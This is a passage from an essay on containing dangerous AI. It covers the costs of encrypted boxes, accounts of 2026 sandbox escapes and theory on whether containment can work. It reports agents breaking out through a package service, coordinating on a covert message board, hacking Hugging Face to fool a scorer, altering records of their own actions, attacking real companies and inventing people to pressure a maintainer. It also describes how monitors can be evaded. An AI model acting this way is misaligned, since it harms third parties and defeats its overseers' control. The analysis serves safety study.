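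Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data* quotes an estimate that FHE takes thousands or even tens of thousands of times longer than normal computing on today's processors. If the factor is 10,000 and Heracles makes all encrypted work 5,000 times faster, that work would take twice as long as unencrypted work on the server processor. But companies run large models on graphics chips, and in tests by Jayashankar and colleagues, a B200 graphics chip ran Llama 3 8B about 75 times faster than an ordinary processor. Encrypted work on Heracles would therefore be about 150 times slower than unencrypted work on a B200.

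Even this is optimistic, because a whole program rarely speeds up as much as its individual operations. Moving data also takes time, and Bel-0's evaluation keys alone would almost fill Heracles's 48 gigabytes of fast memory.

*WHET* (2026) proposes a chip that would do encrypted work 12 to 15 times faster than a B200. If that held for language models, it would cut a 2,000- to 3,000-fold slowdown to between 130- and 250-fold. *FHE can't save us* argues that hardware can't remove the rest, since encryption multiplies the data and the operations by 100 to 1,000 on any chip. CKKS fits this argument, since it turns two bytes into 720. A slowdown of about 100-fold seems possible within several years, but reaching 10-fold would probably require a much more compact kind of encryption.

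### What an encrypted training run would cost

Meta reported that training Llama 3 8B took about 1.3 million H100-hours. The table assumes that each chip rents for $2 per hour and that the work could be spread evenly over 100,000 chips.

| Slowdown | H100 hours | Cost | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 million | $2.6 million | 13 hours |
| 1,000 times | 1.3 billion | $2.6 billion | 18 months |
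| 1,000,000 times | 1.3 trillion | $2.6 trillion | Nearly 1,500 years |

A rich company could afford the middle row, but it would get a 2024 model that doesn't need boxing. Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model from the same year, took about 31 million chip-hours to train. With a 1,000-fold slowdown, training it would cost $62 billion and take 35 years on the same chips. Encrypting the training of a frontier model is therefore out of reach at today's slowdown, even if the exponential formula is wrong.

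### Whether MPC would be faster

Lysandre Terrisse recommends secure multi-party computation (MPC) partly for its speed. In Terrisse's demonstration, a large pattern in Conway's Game of Life ran at about one step per second, only three times slower than without cryptography. In theory, MPC with a fixed number of machines multiplies the number of operations only by a constant.

The demonstration is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how fast an encrypted AI would run. The ordinary version needed a third of a second per step, which is slow for the Game of Life, and cryptography adds relatively little time to a program that is already slow. All three sets of shares were also on one computer, so the "machines" could exchange messages almost instantly. In a real box, the machines would have to be far apart, or the shares might leak from one to another.

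Terrisse suggests a distance of at least a kilometer, since researchers have confirmed covert channels that reach 87.5 meters and suspect some that reach several hundred. Even at the speed of light, a message takes 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometer, and a modern processor can carry out thousands of instructions in that time. A message between opposite sides of the Earth takes at least 0.04 seconds.

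The machines have to communicate whenever they multiply. They can handle all multiplications that don't depend on each other in a single exchange, and they can prepare the random numbers beforehand, so the delay depends on how many multiplications must happen one after another. A million successive exchanges would add about 3 seconds at a distance of one kilometer, but around 12 hours across the Earth. Rival governments could therefore share a box with fairly little delay if they put their machines in neighboring buildings, but they would lose much of the speed if each kept its machine in its own country.

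Using more machines can reduce the number of exchanges. With five instead of three, the machines can do two multiplications in a row before they have to turn the curve back into a line. But each extra machine increases the total data they send each other.

Existing systems don't show a clear advantage for MPC. Jayashankar and colleagues cite BOLT, which combines MPC with homomorphic encryption and takes 91 seconds to run BERT-Base, even on a fast local network. Their own system uses only FHE and takes 8.8 seconds on eight B200s. The comparison is a little unfair to Terrisse's proposal, because BOLT involves two parties, and two parties can't run arbitrary programs without computational assumptions. Three machines can use much simpler arithmetic, but measuring how much faster that is would require running a language model with its weights split among three machines.

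*FHE can't save us* concludes the opposite, that MPC would make the box at least another 100 times slower. But it describes adding MPC on top of FHE to spread control over several parties, whereas Terrisse would replace FHE with MPC.

### Who would pay for it

Companies build AI mainly to deploy it, and an encrypted AI is slower, more expensive and less useful than its competitors. *FHE can't save us* points out that even a tenfold slowdown, far better than anything available, would require a company to have ten times its present computing budget. The companies most able to build such a box would also lose the most by using it. A law could require all of them to use one, but it would have to cover every serious competitor, including those abroad.

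Privacy gives companies a different reason to invest in FHE. De Poorter mentions that Samsung banned ChatGPT after employees leaked sensitive information, and Belfort hopes that dedicated hardware will make encrypted AI cheaper by 2029 than running a model in-house. If businesses pay for faster encryption to protect their own data, the price of an encrypted box should fall. But those customers want to hide their questions from the company that runs the model. They don't need encrypted weights, so there would still be no market for the most expensive part of the box.

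### Who would hold the keys

Whoever held the keys to a working encrypted box would decide whether and when anyone could use what might be the most capable AI in the world. *FHE can't save us* suggests this power could be as dangerous as a misaligned AI. The encryption would also keep a regulator from seeing what the AI was working on.

Splitting the key so that five of seven holders must agree would stop any government from using the AI alone. But any three holders could then block its use, even if the AI had found a cure that everyone else wanted. Requiring fewer holders to agree would make a veto harder but a conspiracy easier. The holders could also run the computers. Giving that job to a separate group would make coordination harder, but it would also make it harder for one party to take control. Under any of these arrangements, the public would have a say only if the holders answered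 to it.

### Paying for one computation

Christiano's scheme needs Hal to run only once and produce one design, not to serve millions of people as an encrypted assistant. A slowdown of several thousand times could be acceptable if that design were worth trillions of dollars or prevented a catastrophe.

Bel-0's speed gives a rough idea of the cost. At 1.7 tokens per second, it would take about a week to write a million tokens, the length of several long novels. If a B200 costs $5 an hour, the eight chips would cost about $6,500 for that week. A model 100 times as large might cost $650,000, and if encrypting the weights multiplied the cost by another 100, the total would be $65 million. Companies already spend amounts in that range on training a leading model.

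Time would be a bigger problem than money. On the same eight chips, the larger model would need almost two years, not counting any extra time for encrypted weights. Adding chips increases speed less than proportionally because they spend much of their time waiting for one another. You et al. ran Llama 3 8B only 3.7 times faster on eight H100s than on one. A million tokens may also be far too few for designing a safe AI, and Bel-0 can't yet process more than 513 tokens at a time.

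This calculation covers only running Hal, so it assumes somebody could train Hal safely without encryption. It also assumes the answer would arrive in time. If a competitor is a year behind and doesn't use a box, an encrypted run that takes two years finishes too late.

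## What the AI escapes of 2026 show about containment

The boxes that AI companies used in 2026 were ordinary sandboxes, not encrypted ones, and AI models got past several of them. Most of the serious cases happened while people were testing how well the models could hack, with the usual safeguards turned down so that the tests would measure their full ability. The causes differed a lot:

| What went wrong | Whose models | When | Consequence |
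|---|---|---|---|
| The models got through a barrier by using unknown bugs | OpenAI's | May to July | They broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems |
| An outside vendor had left internet access on by mistake | Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Meta's and Google's | From April | They broke into several real organizations |
| The testers had switched internet access on deliberately | Anthropic's and OpenAI's | 25 to 28 July | They took 19 unsanctioned actions, with no known harm |

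Only the Hugging Face case provides much evidence about whether a working sandbox can hold a capable model, because in the other two the way out was already open.

### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. The OpenAI models that attacked it ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could use one internal service, which fetched approved software packages and was connected to the internet.

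The trouble started with a task that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that on 8 May a model in training needed files from a Google Drive it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to get them through the package service, and left a file there. Four days later, another agent (a model working through a task by itself) left a note in the service asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet.

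OpenAI had several chances to notice. The dates below come from CyberScoop, Axios, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
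| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4 July | The agents' traffic crashed the package service | OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | None |
| 11 to 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaked | None |
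| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A second alert flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and traced the attack to its own models the next day |

OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible. Its models had first reached the internet 54 days before the alert that finally led to an investigation.

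The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

This is close to what critics of boxing had predicted. The agents found and exploited bugs that the software's makers didn't know about. They also used a publicly known flaw that OpenAI hadn't yet patched on a Linux machine. The agents stood out for combining several flaws and for their persistence, but as one expert told Scientific American, they did not invent a wholly new method of hacking.

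### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

METR and Redwood Research, two independent organizations that examined transcripts from 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request, found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI had at first thought they did it to steal the answers. By pooling what they knew, the agents had already learned to produce an answer to any task within hours, but they expected the scorer to reject answers they had obtained improperly. They also ran a large project to alter the records of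 their own actions. None of this raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how they got their answers.

The motive resembles that of the Super Mario AI that Babcock and colleagues imagined in 2016. They also wanted containers to keep simultaneous tests from communicating. OpenAI's sandboxes did not do this reliably, so the agents could achieve much more, because an agent that found a way past one barrier could tell hundreds of others. METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

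Some of the agents refused. A few called the attack unethical and left, and some took destructive action to stop others from moving private data. One agent suggested politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another vetoed this as social engineering. But the refusals did not always last. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

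### Why the alarms did not stop them

On 27 June, the weak part of the trusted base was the people at OpenAI and the rules they worked under. The alert worked, and the staff who received it correctly traced it to the message board, but they then decided that the test could go on. A better detector would also have helped.

OpenAI already had a system that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the attack. Fortune (2026) points out that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real goals.

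The 956 secrets that the agents could read inside OpenAI included credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool, so the monitoring was itself within their reach. If an operator puts the monitoring on the same network as the AI, its protection depends on the sandbox whose failure it is supposed to detect. Guillotine, the proposed computer for dangerous AIs, avoids this by giving the supervising software its own processors and memory.

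### OpenAI's changes and the September escape

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. It isolated its sandboxes more strictly and redesigned its network so that breaking one component should no longer be enough to reach the internet. It began training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents.

It also now requires staff to pause the run if they can't show within 30 minutes of a serious alert that it is a false alarm. This rule might well have stopped the attack in June, because the staff on duty knew that the activity was real and wouldn't have had to judge whether it was dangerous.

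There was another escape on 20 September, when an agent being tested on searching for information, with no permission to use the internet, found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through a routine network service. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI stopped running all of its most capable models while it closed the gap. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch had also failed. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and expected to have to "hit pause" again.

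Asking a chatbot a question is less serious than breaking into Hugging Face, but it happened a month after OpenAI had announced its improvements, when the company had strong reason to secure its sandboxes. Lampson doubted in 1973 that anyone could rigorously list every channel out of even a moderately complicated system. OpenAI seems to have missed one, and it was an ordinary service rather than a covert channel.

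### The vendor that left the internet on

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behavior. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. The models didn't need to escape, because the test environment was connected to the internet. It belonged to Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, and Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about whether it was connected. Claude had been told that it had no internet access and should attack a fictional target, so it mostly assumed the real systems it found were part of the exercise.

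In four of the runs, the target's invented name happened to match a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its staff normally check for this but missed the match. The vendor says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were hard to spot because a hacking test is full of suspicious activity even when it goes to plan, so an alarm that looks for attacks is no use.

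The three Claude models reacted differently when they came across signs that their targets were real:

- **Opus 4.7**, the oldest, recognized that it was attacking a real company and carried on.
- **Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. It had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but talked itself into believing that everything was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
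- **An unreleased research model** concluded that its target was real and stopped, although it had already broken in.

The other companies' disclosures followed over the next two months. OpenAI (2026) said on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website in the same environment. Two days later, Meta confirmed that one of its models had behaved similarly after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access (Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during testing (Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Geller (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, attributes the break-ins to the same defects that had affected the other three AI companies.

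The four laboratories' disclosures mostly describe one vendor's mistake. Irregular says the reports that followed Anthropic's are about the same underlying issue and are not materially separate incidents. The disclosures are good evidence that a single wrong setting can go unnoticed by several careful organizations for months, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the models could have got through a properly closed barrier.

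Anthropic admitted that it had been relying largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company now asks of outside testers. They should check before every test that the sandbox is sealed, and have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also make sure that the task has a solution, and give the model an instruction, such as not to access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. The instruction still applies if the settings are wrong, whereas a false statement that the model has no access gives it a reason to treat real computers as imaginary.

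There are probably more incidents that nobody has made public. Google disclosed its incidents four months after they happened in May, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens of other cases of unauthorized activity, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. OpenAI also took weeks to disclose that its agents had used a German wiki as a message board (TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*). The law rarely requires companies to disclose incidents. The new laws in California and New York apply only to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026).

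### The UK test with internet access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did not block internet access in its July test because it wanted to see what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. The models were supposed to attack only a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions outside that network, across 10 of 122 runs.

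In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring then detected unusual data leaving its systems, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but said the margin had sometimes been narrow and had depended on people being vigilant.

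In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. As with ExploitGym, this may have pushed them toward more extreme methods, but AISI saw the same behavior in runs with correct instructions. AISI had also never explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet, which had not seemed necessary for models with safety training.

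AISI had separately isolated the agents from its own internal systems, and none of them tried to breach that barrier. This is mildly reassuring, though the agents had little reason to try when they already had internet access.

### Whether anyone has tried competent containment

In Cryptography Engineering's *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Matthew Green describes the argument that followed between security engineers and alignment researchers. The security engineers say that working sandboxes can be built but the AI companies haven't built them. They want the companies to hire people who know how, and to give them the authority to overrule researchers. The alignment researchers say that no sandbox will hold a sufficiently intelligent agent, particularly one that needs tools and information to do its job, and that the only lasting solution is to build agents that don't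 want to do harm.

Much of what happened in 2026 supports the security engineers. OpenAI let a test continue after tracing an alert to unauthorized activity, left a known flaw unpatched for weeks, and was still working out in August who had the power to stop a run. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit safety systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that a sandbox with a connection to a package service was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants often cut their safety systems off from the internet altogether. Green agrees with the engineers this far, and concludes that we can't yet tell whether the models or the bad infrastructure is to blame.

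An anonymous OpenAI employee gave Booth the opposite view. The employee said that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that the company always tried to patch the holes, but "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) relays a test that supports this for off-the-shelf virtual machines. GPT-5.6-Cyber defeated one often enough to convince the tester that such machines can't hold a model with strong hacking skills. Even a harmless-looking feature, such as a display, added to the attack surface.

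An off-the-shelf virtual machine is much weaker than the strongest box anyone could build. None of the known incidents involved a formally verified kernel, an encrypted AI or a computer like Guillotine, so they don't show that those would fail. A stronger box might have held these models easily. None of the incidents involved a superhuman system either. The models were very good hackers, but they used familiar kinds of attack, left obvious traces and crashed the service they depended on. A much more capable system might have avoided every mistake that exposed them.

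Green doubts that stronger barriers are enough, mainly because researchers can't seal an agent off completely and still train or test it on realistic work. The agent may need to download software, search databases or use hundreds of tools, and a sealed environment also makes it obvious to the agent that it is in a test. He compares this partial containment to a prison with impregnable walls whose front gate stands open all day for visitors and packages. The walls are still useful because they force all traffic through the gate, but somebody has to inspect it.

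This is the familiar problem that a useful box needs an output, and it seems to affect some tests more than others. ExploitGym needed a package service, but OpenAI could have supplied a fixed set of packages on a disk and cut the connection. That would have inconvenienced its researchers, who constantly change their test environments. It is harder to cut the connection when training an agent to do research on the live internet, because a fixed copy on a disk can't replace it.

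### A guard that must itself be trusted

Agents produce far more data than people can read, so Green expects other models to inspect it. A company would run a capable agent in a sandbox and use a cheaper, less intelligent model to monitor it. The company would have to trust the monitor, which must also be capable enough to interpret what the agent is doing. Green argues that if nobody knows how to build a trustworthy model, adding a monitor only shifts the problem from trusting the agent to trusting the monitor.

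METR saw a hint of this when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to review transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. The model "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so it may have been more sympathetic to the agent than another model would be.

Some decisions don't need an intelligent guard, though. A simple program can end a run as soon as a sealed sandbox connects to the internet, and the agent can't argue with it. Anthropic now uses a classifier, a model trained for one narrow judgment, that blocks an apparent escape attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Green's objection is strongest when the connection is legitimate and the guard has to decide whether a message is harmful.

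Meta's personal agent, Muse, combines the two approaches. It runs in a container with no access to the user's passwords. Outside the container, a classifier assesses whether each action is safe, and a component with fixed rules makes the final decision. Green admires the design but expects an attack to get through eventually, because today's agents too readily obey whoever can put text in front of them. The agent that went ahead after reading "GO" is an example. A harmful instruction could spread from one person's agent to another's through email or shared documents while every agent stayed inside its sandbox. Stronger sandboxes wouldn't help much, since each agent would be using only the access its owner had given it.

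### How much a model's disposition matters

Containment depends on the model as well as the sandbox. When AISI tested different models in the same sandbox, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models never did in a combined 44 runs. Some of those five may have been less capable rather than better behaved, and the comparison can't separate the two.

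OpenAI noticed that its earlier models stopped when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, whereas a newer one, built to work on long tasks, often kept looking for a way around them (OpenAI). When the company later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

Training can make a model more or less likely to break out. Anthropic deliberately trained one model on 80 real training environments in which it could cheat. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It behaved much worse than it had before this training, and much worse than several models Anthropic had released. Another model simulated the outside world, so no real systems were at risk, but the result suggests that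 rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks can also make it more likely to attack its box.

Even if a model rarely goes out of bounds, the risk adds up for a company that runs thousands of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in only 1 of its 35 runs at AISI. If that were its true rate and each run were independent, there would be about a 94% chance of it happening at least once in 100 runs. A model's disposition can greatly reduce how often it tests a barrier, but the barrier still has to hold when the model does test it.

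## Whether containment can be won in principle

The boxes that failed in 2026 were ordinary sandboxes, so they can't show whether a far better box would hold a far more capable AI. Some researchers think that theory can answer this before anyone has to try. But people who say that nothing can contain a superhuman AI may mean quite different things:

- Containment is mathematically impossible, so no box could work however well people built it.
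- Containment is practically unwinnable. A perfect box might exist in theory, but people who make mistakes will never build one that holds against a much more capable opponent.
- Containment is merely unreliable. Boxes hold some systems some of the time, and nobody can be sure beforehand which ones.

### The incomputability theorem

The best-known argument that containment is mathematically impossible comes from Alfonseca and colleagues, who released it in 2016 and published it in a journal in 2021. It rests on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program with a given input will ever stop. For many programs the answer is obvious, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method gives the correct answer in every case.

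*What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) outlines the proof. Suppose somebody had an infallible predictor of whether programs stop. You could then write a program that applies the predictor to its own code and does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping otherwise. Either prediction would be wrong, so the predictor can't exist. More computing power doesn't help, and a superintelligence couldn't build the predictor.

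The theorem about containment shows that a perfect detector of harm would also be a perfect predictor of halting:

1. Suppose someone has written a function, Harm(R, D), that takes any program R and any input D. It always finishes, and it correctly reports whether running R on D would harm people.
2. Pick any program T and input I for which you want to know whether T stops. T only computes and has no connection to the outside world, so it can't hurt anyone.
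3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions. It first runs T on I, and then it does something that harms people.
4. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to its second instruction and does the harm. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets there.
5. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer is "harmful" exactly when T stops.
6. You could do this for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm can't exist.

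A second function, Control(R, D), would run a program if Harm classifies it as harmless and block it otherwise. Control can't work without Harm. To apply the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program and take at least one harmful action. They conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable".

The proof is sound, but its presentation became more careful. Alfonseca and colleagues called containment impossible in principle in their 2016 abstract, but narrowed the claim to "total containment" in the 2021 abstract. The journal version also accepts approximate solutions, which at best would leave "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". This is much less alarming than the headline of the Max Planck Society's press statement, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

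### Isolation without a verdict on harm

Under the paper's definition, a machine is containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. That requires a perfect censor, which blocks every harmful action and allows every harmless one, whereas a box doesn't have to tell them apart. A lead container for radioactive material works without predicting which atom will decay next, and a computer with no connections confines good and bad programs equally well.

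The proof depends on isolation. In step 2, T is harmless only because it can't reach the outside world. Alfonseca and colleagues also require Harm to simulate a suspect program without letting it affect anything. Neither would be possible if running programs couldn't be isolated, so the theorem can hardly show that isolation fails.

The journal version assumes that a superintelligence has already been contained perfectly, then considers whether experts could test it and guarantee that it was safe to let out. The theorem is therefore mainly about the release test, which Christiano also considered the weak point of the encrypted box. The quarantine part of that scheme isolates the AI without judging whether it is safe, since the evaluator does the same arithmetic whether the AI is friendly or hostile.

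Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, apply this idea to ordinary agent software, in which a program called a framework turns the model's requests into actions such as writing a file. In their machine-checked proof, they replaced the model with a placeholder that could return any request. They proved that a small framework called PocketFlow lets out only actions that its policy allows, whatever the request, so the result doesn't depend on predicting what the AI will do.

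The guarantee assumes that every effect on the outside world passes through the framework. It doesn't cover bugs in the trusted base (the operating system, the sandbox and the hardware), and Moon and Varshney recommend putting an ordinary sandbox underneath to limit the damage from those. It also doesn't cover the meaning of what the AI writes, so a permitted email can still contain a lie. Both gaps are serious, but they are familiar problems and don't stem from the halting problem.

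### Judging one program at a time

The release test must give a verdict on the program being tested, but not on every possible program. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs". The remark carries more weight because Yampolskiy thinks that AI is uncontrollable.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, develops the same objection. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is entirely predictable. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have likewise proved properties of particular operating systems, such as seL4.

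Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this by arguing that formal verification works only for very restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence could run any program. CSER replies that developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs. This answer seems weaker today, because many AI agents are useful precisely because they write and run new code. But an operator can prove that a sandbox restricts such code without knowing what the code does.

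Some particular programs are still very hard to judge. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved, although no exception exists below 4 × 10¹⁸. Watching it run would reveal any misbehaviour but could never prove that it is safe.

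A hostile AI could deliberately write programs like this. Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's colleagues, warns in the Max Planck Society's statement that you might not know whether the checker was still analyzing the threat or had already stopped a harmful AI. But an operator can give the checker an hour and reject whatever it hasn't approved by then. The operator will lose the use of some harmless programs this way, but the checker needn't approve any harmful ones.

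Some everyday software works this way. Pérez-Acle cites the part of Linux that checks small extensions to the kernel. It accepts only those it can prove safe, so it also rejects some harmless ones. The share of harmless programs rejected can rise quickly with program size. In tests on tiny model programs, the simplest safe rule accepted 71.9% of the harmless programs with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

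Limiting how long the program can run also removes the impossibility, since you can find out whether it misbehaves within an hour by running it for an hour in a sandbox. Pérez-Acle proves a theorem, in the same family as the one against containment, that no checker that is always right can do this much faster. If one could, a program could run the checker on itself and use the remaining time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

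Such awkward programs are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, watching for 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones. Watching for 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. This is reassuring about programs that are unsafe by accident, but much less so about a superintelligence that knows how the checker works.

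No method can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest avoiding this problem by building an AI entirely from operations already proved aligned and requiring it to stop after a finite number of steps. It is far from clear that anyone could make a very capable AI this way, because a neural network gets its abilities from training rather than from parts with known properties.

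Not everyone agrees that the theorem uses the right definition. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) examines Rice's theorem, which in 1953 extended Turing's result to any property of a program's output. Fox thinks a contained machine must also leak nothing while it works, and a machine could leak a secret by writing it into memory and then erasing it. Two programs with the same output can differ in this respect, so Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether any method could recognize contained machines. Fox still suspects that none could, partly because Yudkowsky, playing a boxed AI, talked some gatekeepers into releasing him. That seems a poor reason, since people's susceptibility to persuasion doesn't affect what an algorithm can compute.

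*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) describes what you have to give up to escape such results: some of the AI's generality, a limit on how long checking takes, or the exactness of the guarantee. Operators who reject everything they can't verify give up exactness. They will block many harmless things, which seems acceptable when the AI is dangerous.

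### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy relies on more than the theorem. He defines the control problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and argues that complete control is impossible. Boxing is one of many methods he rejects.

One of the arguments is a paradox in which an AI ordered to disobey violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys. This may show that perfect obedience is an incoherent goal, but it has little to do with boxing, because a box doesn't depend on the AI following orders.

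Operators don't need to predict every decision of a superintelligence to contain it. If a person could do so, that person would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. Haider likewise defines complete control as full predictability together with total adherence to safety requirements, and argues from the halting problem and Gödel's theorem that it is unattainable. But a box has to guarantee only a few facts about what can leave it. Similarly, a beginner can't guess a chess champion's next move, but can be certain that the champion's bishop will stay on squares of one color.

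Yampolskiy's argument from experience is harder to dismiss. He says that every security system eventually fails: "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." How much this matters depends on how long the box has to last. A box with a 1% chance of failure per year has a 63% chance of failing within a century, but only about a 0.03% chance of failing within a ten-day run. Yampolskiy accepts something close to this, and describes boxing and similar methods as temporary measures at best.

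The theorem rules out a release test that approves every safe program and no dangerous one, but nobody has shown that containment itself is mathematically impossible.

### One hole against every hole

The practical argument starts from the fact that defenders have to close every hole that matters, while the AI needs to find only one. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, admits in *The zero-days are numbered* that this had long given attackers the advantage, since "they only need to find one chink in the armor". Software companies had quietly accepted that they couldn't get rid of every exploitable bug, so they tried to make attacks too expensive for most people.

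*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats the search for a flaw as a race between the defenders and the AI. Each side finds the flaw at a random time, sooner on average if it searches harder. If the defenders search nine times as effectively as the AI, they find a given flaw first 90% of the time, but they have to win the race for every flaw. The table assumes that the flaws are independent.

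| Exploitable flaws in the box | Chance that defenders find all of them first, if nine times as effective | Advantage needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9 times |
| 5 | 59% | 47 times |
| 50 | 0.5% | 474 times |

The advantage defenders need grows roughly in proportion to the number of flaws. This is another reason to keep the trusted base small, since a million lines of code would contain about five exploitable bugs by the earlier illustrative estimate.

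But the defenders can also start early. Suppose they take a month on average to find a given flaw. If they search for six months before the AI arrives, each flaw has only a 0.25% chance of having escaped them, and even a box that began with 50 flaws has an 88% chance of having none left. This works only if they fix what they find. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) attaches the same condition when it agrees that AI bug-finding favors defenders.

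The calculation breaks down if a superhuman AI can find kinds of flaw that the defenders can't recognize, however long they search.

Mozilla doesn't expect AI to find such flaws. It argues that people design software like Firefox in separate modules so they can reason about it, which limits how strange its bugs can be. It adds that attackers gain most when skilled people can find bugs that automated tools can't, and that AI is closing this gap. But a similar gap could open between a boxed superintelligence and everyone outside. Mozilla also warns that AI-written code may become too complicated for people to understand. The builders of a box can avoid that by insisting on short, readable code, though they can't do much about the processor it runs on.

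### What extra layers are worth

The usual remedy for imperfect barriers is to layer several of them. If three independent layers each fail 10% of the time, an AI that gets one attempt has a 0.1% chance of escaping (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

The AI may get many more attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table shows how adding layers lowers the chance of escape and adding attempts raises it, if every layer fails 10% of the time.

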